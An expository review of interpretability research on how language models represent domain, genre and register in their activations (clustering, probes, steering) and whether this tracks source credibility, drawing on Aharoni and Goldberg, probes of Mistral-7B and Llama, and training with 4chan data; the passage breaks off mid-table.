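# How language models group text by domain and genre without labels, and whether this tracks source credibility

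## What domain, genre and credibility mean, and how they are looked for inside a model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from the words before it. Its training text comes from many places, such as news sites, court records, medical papers and discussion forums, and usually has no label for its type or origin. Models trained this way still learn to represent different kinds of text differently. Whether they also represent how much a source deserves to be believed is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse.

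Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the vector at each position as a running total. Each layer adds the output of an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and then the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The vectors a text produces at each layer are the model's activations, or its representation of the text. Because of attention, the vector for the last word of a paragraph can carry information about the whole paragraph. The model uses the final layer's vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token.

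### One false claim in two documents

Suppose two documents falsely claim that zinc tablets cure malaria. One looks like a journal article: "In a cohort of 212 adults, oral zinc cleared the parasite within 48 hours." The other is a forum post: "my uncle took zinc for two days and the malaria was gone, doctors won't tell you this."

Both sentences have the same topic, which is what a text is about. They differ in genre, the conventional type of a text (here, a research article and a forum post), and in register, the way people use language in a situation (technical in the first, conversational in the second). Surface style is the wording, formatting and tone that a reader can recognise without checking whether the claim is true, such as the sample size in the first sentence and the missing capital in the second. The source is whoever is responsible for the text, here the journal or the person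 with the forum account.

Source reliability is how often a source's claims are true. Neither sentence shows how reliable its source is, since the journal may print anything for a fee and the forum user may be a nurse who is usually right but wrong here. Source credibility is how far a reader or a model treats a source as reliable. Most readers would find the journal more credible, but on this claim their extra trust would be misplaced.

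Researchers use the terms "genre" and "register" differently. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) defines registers as "situationally characterized text varieties", such as news, reviews and song lyrics, and notes that computational linguists more often call these categories "genres". *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2024) defines genre as a text's communicative purpose, which, unlike register and style, stays constant across a complete text.

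"Domain" is the loosest of the terms. A domain is a body of text with shared traits, but *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls the term overloaded, and *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) breaks it into provenance, topic and genre. In experiments, a text's domain is usually the corpus it came from. *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (Aharoni and Goldberg, 2020) criticises this convention because one web crawl holds many styles and topics, and a legal corpus can contain a line about viruses. A model that separates medical leaflets from film subtitles may therefore be separating them by topic, genre, style or all three.

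People find the task hard too. Barrett's team had three annotators label each of 9,124 sentences drawn from 11 genres. The majority label matched the recorded genre for 68% of single sentences and 81% of longer passages, mostly five sentences long. All three annotators labeled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, though it came from fiction. Some of the errors models make on short texts will also occur because the text doesn't contain enough information to identify its genre.

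Credibility has no agreed definition either, according to Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*. They apply the term to a piece of content or to the source that spreads it, and note that content can lack credibility without being false. They also separate signals in the content, such as emotional appeals and persuasion techniques, from signals in its context, such as a website's reputation. A model given bare text has only the content, unless the text names its source. It can then use named-source reputation, meaning whatever it has learned about an outlet that it can identify by name, logo or web address. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe how people judge a message by its source and also judge a source by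 its messages.

### Why prediction rewards recognising the domain

The best next-word prediction depends on the kind of document. For any division of the training text into domains D, probability theory gives

p(next word | context) = Σ over D of p(next word | context, D) × p(D | context)

The first factor is how a document of that domain would continue. The second is the probability, given the words so far, that the document belongs to that domain. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, built a model that uses this sum openly. It has eight sets of expert networks, one for each training corpus, and weights them by Bayes' rule:

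p(D | context) ∝ p(context | D) × p(D)

Given text from the discussion site Reddit, it put about 80% of the weight on the Reddit expert, 11% on general web pages and 8% on news. An ordinary model has no such experts and no list of domains, but the equation still holds for its training text. A model that predicts that text nearly as well as possible must therefore behave roughly as if it had computed the sum.

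In the zinc example, suppose a reader starts with even odds between "journal article" and "forum post". Suppose also that, given the words already seen, "cohort" is 4 times as likely at its place in a journal article as in a forum post, "oral" 3 times and "parasite" twice. Multiplying these ratios updates the odds to 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 to 1 in favor of the journal article, a probability of 24/25, or 96%.

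A possible next word might have a 10% chance in journal articles and a 1% chance in forum posts. At even odds between the two genres, its overall probability is 5.5%. After the update, it is 0.96 × 10% + 0.04 × 1%, or about 9.6%. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, so if this word comes next, the penalty drops from 2.90 to 2.34. Over billions of words, reductions of this size are enough to train the model to infer genre without labelled documents.

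Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, derive the general result that when training text comes from several sources with different statistics, a well-trained model's uncertainty falls as it reads. This is partly because the model infers which source the text came from. In one of their toy datasets, half the sequences mention only a Mr. Wonka and half only a Mr. Dursley. A small transformer's predictions are uncertain at the first name and confident at later ones. Sources that share a vocabulary and differ only in word frequencies take longer to tell apart. With a large number of coins, each biased differently, the excess uncertainty halves each time the sequence length doubles. The paper lists language, genre, author and attitude as successive refinements of this inference. Xie and Liang (2021) made a similar case earlier in *An Explanation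 of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, with a hidden "document-level concept" in place of the source.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens in text closer to real prose than toy data. Jerpelea had an existing model write 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable with eight values nudged its word choices, changing value about every 20 tokens. He then trained a small transformer from scratch on only this text. A linear readout of the transformer's activations identified the current value correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process and about 12.5% for guessing. The variable had no meaning that a reader would notice, but it was useful for prediction. Genre usually stays the same throughout a document and leaves much clearer traces, so it should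 be easier to pick up.

The sum has one factor for how documents of a certain kind continue and another for which kind this document is, and neither measures whether a statement is true. If forum posts often follow "zinc cures" with "malaria", a good predictor of forum posts will too, and training will reward that prediction as much as it would reward predicting a true statement.

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares several Bayesian models of testimony from epistemology, which prescribe how a listener should treat a source's report. In a simple model of this sort, a source asserts a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. One assertion then multiplies the odds of the claim by 9, so a claim that began at 10% rises to 50%. This calculation includes the truth of the claim as a variable, whereas the 24-to-1 update concerns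 only the type of document. The choice of D could still reflect reliability if reliable and unreliable sources continue their texts differently enough that separating them improves prediction. Only experiments can show whether trained models make that separation.

### Clustering, probes and interventions

Clustering groups vectors by similarity without using labels. A researcher feeds sentences to a model, averages the activations of each sentence into one vector, and runs an algorithm that sorts the vectors into a chosen number of groups. The researcher then uses the true labels to compute purity, the share of sentences whose label matches the most common label in their cluster. If 80 of the 100 sentences in a cluster come from legal texts, those 80 count as correct. Aharoni and Goldberg found that models from 2018 and 2019 could sort sentences from five corpora with up to 90% purity. Purity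 depends partly on the number of clusters, and giving every sentence its own cluster would produce a meaningless score of 100%. Clusters also reflect whatever varies most between texts, so a property that varies less can be present in the activations without affecting the groups.

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict one property from the model's activations. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and picks the label with the highest score. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the property is decodable.

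A probe's success may come partly from the probe itself, though. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are unrelated to language, the probe can learn them only by memorising words. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's real-task score is therefore much weaker evidence about the model under study, even though it almost equals the linear probe's.

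Another check runs the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Even an untrained network's activations carry traces of the input words, and vocabulary alone indicates a good deal about genre, so the probe's margin over the random copy shows what training added. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) use this baseline for genre in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* and take beating it as a sign that their probes do not rely on spurious correlation. This conclusion is too strong, because training also improves a model's representation of topic, and a probe can predict genre from topic whenever the two are correlated in the data. Similarly, a probe that appears to detect credibility may be detecting formality.

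Probes and clusters show only what the activations contain. To find out what the model uses, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Barez and colleagues describe three ways of doing so:

- Amnesic probing removes a property. It takes the direction w that a probe has found and subtracts the part of each activation h that lies along it: h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.
- Activation patching copies part of the activations from one text into the model's run on another, for example from the zinc article into the zinc forum post.
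- Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction while the model is running.

A model causally uses a property if altering its representation of that property changes the output in the expected way. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, untouched by the intervention. A positive result can also mislead, because steering can disturb several properties at once.

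Work on truth probes shows that information can be easy to decode from a model yet have a limited effect on its answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth probe's direction from one layer changed the model's answer on 18% of statements, compared with 0.7% for a small set of randomly chosen features. The direction clearly affected the answers, but most of them stayed the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a linear readout of truth with perfect accuracy, but small pushes along the same direction produced no orderly change in behaviour. This null result is weak evidence, because the model gave no truthful answers in those trials before the pushes, so the test could only have detected an increase. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats readout and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

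### Three questions for every case

1. Is the property decodable? Clusters or a probe must recover it from the activations, and a probe must beat a control task or a random-weight copy.
2. Is it causally used? Removing, patching or steering the representation must change what the model predicts or how it judges a text.
3. Does it follow reliability when surface style is held fixed?

Credibility is the hardest of the three to test, because style and reliability often go together in ordinary text. A clean experiment would need something like two journals whose articles look exactly alike, one right nine times in ten and the other half the time. A model that responds only to the look of a text would treat a new claim from either journal the same way. To do better, it would have to use the journal's name or compare the journal's past claims with what other texts say. The name helps only if the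 model has already learned about the journal, while comparing claims could also work for an unfamiliar source.

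## Sentences from five corpora sorted by BERT and its contemporaries

The idea that language models sort text by domain without labels comes largely from Aharoni and Goldberg, who arrived at it through machine translation. A system that translates medical leaflets learns best from medical text, but web text seldom has domain labels, so someone has to find the medical sentences first. They suspected that pretrained language models had already done much of this sorting, because texts from the same domain use words in similar contexts.

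The sentences came from five English corpora: film and television subtitles, European Medicines Agency documents, European Union legislation, translations of the Koran, and manuals and interface text from open-source software (the "IT" corpus). Each corpus contributed 2,000 distinct sentences. The vector for each sentence is the average of its token vectors from the model's last layer.

To group the 10,000 vectors they fitted a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as coming from k overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

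p(x) = Σ over j of π_j N(x; μ_j, Σ_j)

Here μ_j is the centre of cloud j, Σ_j its shape and π_j its share of the data. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the probability that each cloud produced each sentence and moving and reshaping the clouds to fit the sentences they probably produced. A sentence can therefore belong 70% to one cloud and 30% to another, which suits a line of EU law about medicines because it is both legal and medical text. The corpus labels are used only for scoring.

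### Purity worked out

For N sentences, clusters C_c and true domains D_d, the score is

purity = (1/N) Σ over c of max over d of |C_c ∩ D_d|

Twelve sentences, four each from medicine, law and subtitles, might be grouped into three clusters. Cluster A holds four medical and three legal sentences, cluster B holds three subtitles, and cluster C holds one legal sentence and one subtitle. The most common label in each cluster accounts for 4, 3 and 1 sentences respectively, so purity is 8/12, or 67%. If a fourth cluster is added and A splits cleanly into medicine and law, purity rises to (4 + 3 + 3 + 1)/12, or 92%, although the vectors have not changed. Aharoni and Goldberg's setting of k = 5, with one cluster per corpus, is therefore a harder test than their k = 10 or k = 15.

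With five domains, the most common label always makes up at least a fifth of a cluster, so purity can't fall below 20%. The paper gives 15.08% for random assignment at k = 5, which must come from some other calculation, because the purity formula should give about 21%. The models scored so far above 21% that the error makes no important difference.

### Results by model

The comparison covered two families of language model and two older methods. BERT, its smaller copy DistilBERT and its retrained variant RoBERTa learn by filling in blanked-out words from the context on both sides. GPT-2 and XLNet predict words only from those already seen. Of the older methods, word2vec gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context, and LDA finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. Aharoni and Goldberg clustered the vectors with and without principal component analysis (PCA), which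 keeps only the directions along which the vectors vary most.

| Purity (%) | k = 5, with PCA | k = 15, with PCA | k = 5, no PCA | k = 15, no PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 53.65 | 73.44 | 45.93 | 76.26 |
| BERT-base | 87.66 | 88.37 | 85.74 | 86.37 |
| BERT-large | 85.64 | 89.07 | 68.56 | 86.99 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.61 | 89.94 | 69.88 | 85.91 |
| GPT-2 | 70.30 | 82.56 | 37.82 | 41.45 |
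| XLNet | 55.72 | 72.65 | 30.36 | 48.55 |

LDA reached only 24.31% at k = 5 and 30.79% at k = 15, but it was trained on only the 10,000 sentences, while the other methods had been trained on far more text.

Word2vec is the more informative baseline. Its sentence vectors contain nothing about word order or context, yet with 15 clusters they group three-quarters of the sentences with others from the same corpus. The best model leads word2vec by 34 points at k = 5 and by about 14 at k = 15, so a good part of the sorting requires only knowing which words occur. Others have also found this signal useful. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023) grouped documents by weighted word counts (tf-idf) before training an expert model on each group. In *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025)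 averaged the input-layer vectors of a small language model, which ignores word order, and found this fairly competitive with methods that need more computation for choosing varied training text.

### Why GPT-2 needed dimension reduction

Without PCA, GPT-2 falls from 70% to 38% at k = 5 and from 85% to 39% at k = 10, while BERT-base loses two or three points. GPT-2's drop matters because today's chatbots descend from the same family of next-word predictors. Aharoni and Goldberg note that GPT-2 uses only the context to the left of each word, which may explain why it generally trails BERT but not why PCA roughly doubles its score.

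Work on the geometry of these vectors offers a likely reason. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and would average 0 if vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, which Aharoni and Goldberg used. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this to a few "rogue dimensions" with values far from zero and unusually high variance. Three of the 768 dimensions accounted for about 97% of the average similarity in GPT-2's last layer. When they removed those three and recalculated the similarities, the new values explained only 23% of the variation in the original ones. These dimensions had little influence on GPT-2's predictions, yet a clustering method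 that relies on distance may be sorting sentences by them.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. BERT's last layer also has a rogue dimension, and the other dimensions account for only 21% of the variation, yet BERT-base clusters well without PCA. A Gaussian mixture can also stretch each cloud differently in each direction, which should protect it somewhat from rogue dimensions. But in 768 dimensions it must estimate 295,296 numbers to describe the shape of each cloud, using about 2,000 sentences per cloud. PCA eases that problem for every model. Timkey and van Schijndel corrected for rogue dimensions by standardising every dimension (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation), after which similarities in the late layers agreed better with human judgements. Standardising GPT-2's sentence vectors and clustering them again without PCA would show how much of the drop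 the rogue dimensions caused.

The ranking of models depends on the procedure. Thompson and Mimno (2020), in *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, clustered the vectors of single tokens instead of sentences and got good clusters from GPT-2 and BERT but not from RoBERTa.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few activations in newer models are up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in two fixed dimensions, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break, and they hardly change with the input. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as pervasive. Averaging over tokens would make the result in those dimensions depend on text length. If the first token has a value of 1,000 in some dimension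 and the rest have values near zero, a ten-token sentence averages about 100 and a twenty-token sentence about 50. In a layer where this happens, a clustering algorithm could separate subtitles from legislation because subtitles are shorter.

### The misplaced sentences

Aharoni and Goldberg examined the errors BERT-base made at k = 5. The misplaced sentences averaged 11.62 tokens, compared with 20.5 for the whole set, so BERT had trouble with short texts, as did the annotators in Barrett and colleagues' study.

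Most misplaced sentences fell into the IT and subtitles clusters. The IT cluster included 597 sentences from other corpora, of which 340 contained numbers, such as "34% 25% 34%" from a medical document. The subtitles cluster included 372, such as "What is Avonex?", also from a medical document. Of these 372, 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of sentences overall.

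Other errors followed subject matter. The subtitle "I am Spa'am, high priest of the boars" was grouped with the Koran, and a subtitle about the International Criminal Court was grouped with the legislation. The warning "R65: Harmful: may cause lung damage if swallowed", from a software file, was placed in the medical cluster. Aharoni and Goldberg consider many of these placements sensible and blame the corpus labels for the mismatch. That is fair for the court and lung damage sentences, but in the errors involving numbers and question marks, the sentence's form outweighed its subject. BERT's vectors evidently carry both kinds of information, and the clustering depends on whichever stands out in a given sentence.

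### Selecting training data for translation

Aharoni and Goldberg then pooled about 1.46 million German–English sentence pairs from the five corpora and hid the labels. For each domain, they used a sample of 2,000 of its sentences to try to find the domain's sentences in the pool. Each method selected 500,000 pairs, so random selection would find about 34% of that domain's sentences.

The simpler method averaged the sample's DistilBERT vectors and ranked the pool by cosine similarity to that average. Recall, the share of wanted sentences it found, ranged from 79% for medicine to 99% for the Koran and averaged 89%. An older method by Moore and Lewis averaged 94% recall. It trains one simple word-sequence model on the sample and another on general text, then ranks sentences higher when the first model predicts them better than the second does.

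The recall above 95% came from a further method, which trained DistilBERT to distinguish the sample from other text. The other text came from the bottom two-thirds of the cosine ranking, so that it would include few unlabelled examples of the target domain. Recall ran from 95.7% for subtitles to 99.8% for the Koran and IT. These results are strong enough to be useful in practice, but they depend on training with examples of the target domain. The cosine ranking alone, without this training, did worse than the word-sequence method.

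The effect on translation was smaller. Systems trained on DistilBERT's selections averaged 41.26 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference translation. Systems trained on the Moore–Lewis selections averaged 40.88, compared with 40.22 for the whole pool and 36.92 for a random selection.

Translation systems did better on a new domain when its average BERT vector was close to that of the domain they had trained on. The correlation between similarity and translation quality was 0.81, but this includes the five cases in which the training and test domains were the same. In those cases similarity is 1 by definition and translation is usually at its best, so they probably raise the correlation a good deal.

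### Topic, genre and publisher change together

The sorting doesn't show which features the models encoded, because the corpora differ in topic, genre and publisher at once. The medical sentences concern medicines, come from regulatory documents and have one publisher. The legal sentences concern EU rules, come from statutes and have a different publisher. The Koran differs from both in all three respects. A model that represented only topic could separate most of these corpora, as could one that represented only genre or only each publisher's stock phrases (such as "The marketing authorisation was renewed on 22 May 2002").

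Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, set out the problem in an equation for a document's vector:

X = B_z Z + B_c C + B_u U + ε

Z is the content of interest, such as topic; C is a known attribute, such as source; U is whatever else affects the vector; and ε is noise. The matrices B determine how strongly each shows up in X. The equation assumes that Z and C are uncorrelated. In the five corpora they are almost perfectly correlated, so no analysis of the clusters could distinguish B_z from B_c.

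Fan's team used newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills, and executive orders, all labelled with the same 21 policy topics, which made it possible to separate topic from source. They clustered the vectors from ten embedding models, which are language models trained further to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors. With all three sources pooled, topic purity was between 21% and 33%. The team then applied the smallest linear change to the vectors that stops any linear classifier from identifying the source. Topic purity rose for every model, to between 30% and 48%. Source had been obscuring topic, even in models whose training is supposed to favour meaning. "Source" still combines genre and publisher here, since a bill summary differs from a news story in both.

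On ordinary web pages, by contrast, an embedding model's clusters matched topic much more closely than format. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, labelled a large crawl by 24 topics and, separately, by 24 formats such as tutorial or academic writing. They measured agreement between groupings by normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. Topic and format scored about 0.10 against each other, so they were nearly independent. When the team sorted the model's vectors into 24 clusters, the clusters scored 0.46 against topic and 0.13 against format. These scores barely changed with 576 clusters.

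*Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) separated topic from style. It used Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style*, which tells one story about a bus journey in many styles, and Félix Fénéon's three-line news items, which cover many subjects in one style. GPT-4o rewrote each set to supply the missing combinations of topic and style. Varied topics spread the vectors more widely than varied styles did in 9 of 12 models in French and 11 of 12 in English. Style also had an effect, though in one of the two English comparisons half the models showed a significant effect opposite to the one expected. The result depends on how different the chosen topics and styles were, and there is no common scale for comparing those differences.

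These studies suggest that Aharoni and Goldberg's clusters mainly reflect topic, with genre and publisher contributing an unknown amount. But other representations can emphasize style. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) grouped the same film descriptions in two ways. Ordinary embeddings grouped them by film genre, while features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many mostly inactive components, grouped them by how they were written. Probes trained on labelled web registers are a more direct way to look for such information.

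Aharoni and Goldberg did not assess the reliability of their sources or record error rates, which would make little sense for film dialogue. False drug information written in the European Medicines Agency's format would presumably have ended up in the medical cluster with the genuine documents, because it would share their vocabulary and phrasing.

### Clusters in later models

Most studies of later models use different tests, so their numbers are hard to compare with those for BERT. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave questions on mathematics, medicine, law and the humanities to Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. For each layer, they computed the standard deviation of the activations at the question's last token. Plotted across layers, these values formed a separate curve for each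 domain, and the curves remained separate after fine-tuning. However, question format and wording also differ between the datasets, and a single number per layer could reflect either. The test therefore can't support the researchers' interpretation that the separation reflects fundamental domain characteristics instead of superficial textual features.

Smaller units of text can group in other ways. *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes clusters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that follow particular words, syntax or meaning. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) tested whether neighbouring activations shared a label in material from medicine, mathematics and remote sensing. For text tokens, part-of-speech labels matched slightly better than domain labels, and both matched better than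 chance. Averaging over a sentence, as Aharoni and Goldberg did, blends its nouns and verbs, which leaves domain more prominent.

The range of texts matters as much as their length. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clustered activations from mathematics problems alone. The 225 clusters did not simply reproduce the topic labels. Two language models acting as judges found a shared solution method in 82% and 77% of them. GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, yielded 43 clusters that were pure by topic, but only because all its problems have the same topic label. Differences in method would hardly register in a collection that included the Koran and a software manual, but they become large enough to form clusters when every text is mathematics and subject no longer separates them.

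## Genre and register read from the activations of newer models

A probe can find a property that clustering misses, because the researcher chooses what to look for. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues probed for genre in Mistral-7B, a next-word predictor with 7 billion parameters.

### Genre in Mistral-7B

They used two sets of text. For the first, they gave 669 prompts to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model trained further to follow instructions. GPT-4 Turbo split the answers into passages, mostly single paragraphs, and labelled each one as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative, code or "other". People then checked the labels and removed mistakes, which left 3,238 passages in the five named categories.

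The second set came from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), a collection of nearly 50,000 web pages. Its compilers searched Google for common three-word sequences in late 2012 and sampled the results, rather than hand-picking examples of each register. Four people labelled each page. Benito-Rodriguez's team merged CORE's many narrow categories into eight: news report, informational, opinion, sports report, personal blog, persuasion, discussion and instructional. These contain 23,323 pages, about half the corpus.

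For each text, the team averaged the activations at each layer. They then trained several standard shallow classifiers on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. As a control, they repeated the procedure on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights.

They scored the probes by macro F1. For one category, F1 combines precision P, the share of texts with the predicted label that belong to the category, and recall R, the share of the category's texts that the probe finds:

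F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories, weighting each category equally. The best probes reached a macro F1 of 0.98 on the generated text and 0.71 on CORE. Scores rose with layer depth and beat the random-weight control on both datasets. Genre can therefore be decoded from Mistral-7B's activations, and training made it easier to decode. The two figures slightly overstate performance because each is the best result from many combinations of classifier and layer.

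### Why web pages were harder

Benito-Rodriguez's team attribute the gap to CORE having more categories and to those categories being more similar. The similarity probably matters more. Code is unlike anything else in the generated set, whereas a personal blog and an opinion piece can be nearly the same. CORE's annotators often disagreed about whether a page was narrative or opinion, and many pages mix registers, so a probe that must choose one label will sometimes be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

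Macro F1 also gives small categories as much weight as large ones. CORE's instructional category has only 214 pages, less than 1% of the data, but its test pages, about 43 of them, determine an eighth of the score. A probe with an F1 of 0.75 on each of the other seven categories and 0.40 on this one would score 0.71 overall. The smallest category in the generated set, code, makes up 9% of that set.

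The generated text probably also made the genres easier for a probe to tell apart, because a close relative of the probed model wrote it from prompts meant to produce particular genres, and chatbots usually write very conventional stories. Each of the 669 answers also yielded about six passages. If the team split the data by passage, parts of the same story could appear in both the training and test data, and a probe could match them by a character's name.

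Neither set holds topic fixed. In CORE, sports reports differ from news reports largely in topic, so a probe that detected only sport would do well on the sports category. The random-weight control can't rule this out. A better test would train the probe on some topics and test it on others, with every genre included for each topic. For example, it could train on recipes, stories and news about bread, then test on the same genres about fish.

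Earlier work on genre classifiers shows that this concern is realistic. Laippala, Egbert and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the role of lexis and grammar for the stable identification*, review classifiers that used only four-character sequences and reached 97% accuracy on a selected collection of web pages. These classifiers turned out to rely on topics peculiar to the collection. In another experiment the paper describes, scores dropped when researchers changed the mix of topics in the test data. So a score near 0.98 on selected text is possible without a language model.

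Laippala's team also trained a linear classifier on counts of words and grammatical features from CORE, and it reached an F1 of 74.5% with 26 registers. The scores aren't directly comparable with those in the Mistral study because the categories and documents differ, but simple counts evidently carry much of the information that the Mistral probes needed. Adding grammatical features made the classifier's results more consistent across parts of the corpus, which suggests that grammar depends less on topic than vocabulary does.

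Register classification can also transfer between languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a classifier built on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, and trained on register labels in 16 languages. It reached an average F1 of 66% in 11 languages where it had seen no register labels. Words memorised from the training languages can't easily explain this result, but topics shared across languages could. Training the classifier also changed XLM-R, so the result is weaker evidence than a probe would give of what XLM-R had learned from predicting text.

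Benito-Rodriguez's team also plotted the texts without using their labels. The generated categories formed fairly distinct groups, but the CORE registers overlapped so heavily that the team could hardly tell them apart. This overlap doesn't show that register is too faint in Mistral-7B to form clusters, because the plots used vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a much smaller embedding model, and reduced them to fit in a picture. Testing that would require clustering Mistral's own activations.

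### Phrasing and names in prompts

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) came closer to holding topic fixed. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, each in two ways. One version had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective words ("we") and expressive adjectives ("lovely"), which sociolinguists have found to be more common in women's English. The other version was more direct. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites still asked for the same thing as the original.

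Van Koevering and Field trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 28-layer chat model, using activations averaged over each prompt. The probes identified a prompt's phrasing with 96.2% accuracy at layer 1 and 98.8% at layer 5, and stayed above 96% through the last layer. Each prompt also ended with an instruction to sign off with a particular name. A probe for whether that name was typically a man's or a woman's reached at most 71.7% accuracy.

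The high score for phrasing is unsurprising, because the hedged email prompts averaged 9.0 hedges and the direct ones 3.3, so counting hedges would largely separate them. The probe's chance-level score on the input vectors, before the first layer, is therefore odd, since an average of word vectors should already show whether a prompt is full of "maybe" and "we". The probe may also have partly detected awkward rewriting, because raters gave the hedged prompts 3.35 out of 5 for realism and the direct ones 4.33.

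The low score for names may come from averaging over the prompt's tokens. A name takes up one or two tokens in a prompt of perhaps fifty, so most of its signal is lost in the average. Hedges occur throughout the prompt, so their signal remains. A probe on the name's own token might detect the name's gender much more easily.

In the experiment with names, answers to hedged prompts had a slightly lower reading level than answers to direct ones. Job applications averaged about grade 13.3 for hedged prompts and 13.7 for direct ones, and emails averaged 9.6 and 9.9. These differences are statistically significant. The sign-off name had no significant effect on any measure of the answers' complexity.

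Van Koevering and Field conclude that the network encodes the names but does not use them. However, they probed Llama, while the answers in the experiment with names came from a different model, GPT-4. A separate comparison of four models showed that a small Llama model gave simpler answers to hedged prompts. That comparison did not include names, so whether they affect Llama's answers is still unknown.

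They also replaced all of a layer's activations for a hedged prompt with those for its direct version, which changed Llama's next-word predictions most when done in the early layers. But this replaces everything that differs between the prompts, including their length and exact wording. In a more specific test, they added the hedged direction at layer 5, and moderate steering produced phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "I think". Steering the other way produced formatting errors, and stronger steering in either direction produced repeated words. Llama therefore appears to use something along this direction to choose its wording, but the direction also affects other things that fluent text requires.

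### Adding 4chan to the training text

A probe on a finished model can't show why a property is easy to decode. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a cause in the training text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered web crawl with little toxic language, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

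Their hypothesis was that a model represents rare kinds of text less distinctly. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Li's team define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Each v is a direction of length 1. In two dimensions, the lowest entanglement that three features can all have is 0.5 each, with their lines 60 degrees apart. Moving the activations along one feature's direction then also moves them half as far along the others. In toy transformers with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. Their entanglement fell as the team added more examples.

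Li's team tested this in Olmo with 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written benign and hateful statements with human ratings. They trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads. Average probe accuracy was higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The gain was small, but the number of highly accurate heads also grew.

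ToxiGen's statements are not forum posts, so the probes could not succeed just by recognising 4chan's format. But part of the gain may come from extra training, because the model with 25% 4chan data was trained on 25.7 billion tokens and the model without it on 20.1 billion. Training another model on 25.7 billion tokens of C4 would test this.

The effect on steering was much larger. Li's team pushed the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the models generated text, then used an automatic rater to score the text for toxicity from 0 to 100.

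| Training text | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 only | 41.40 | 36.30 | 28.31 | 19.82 |
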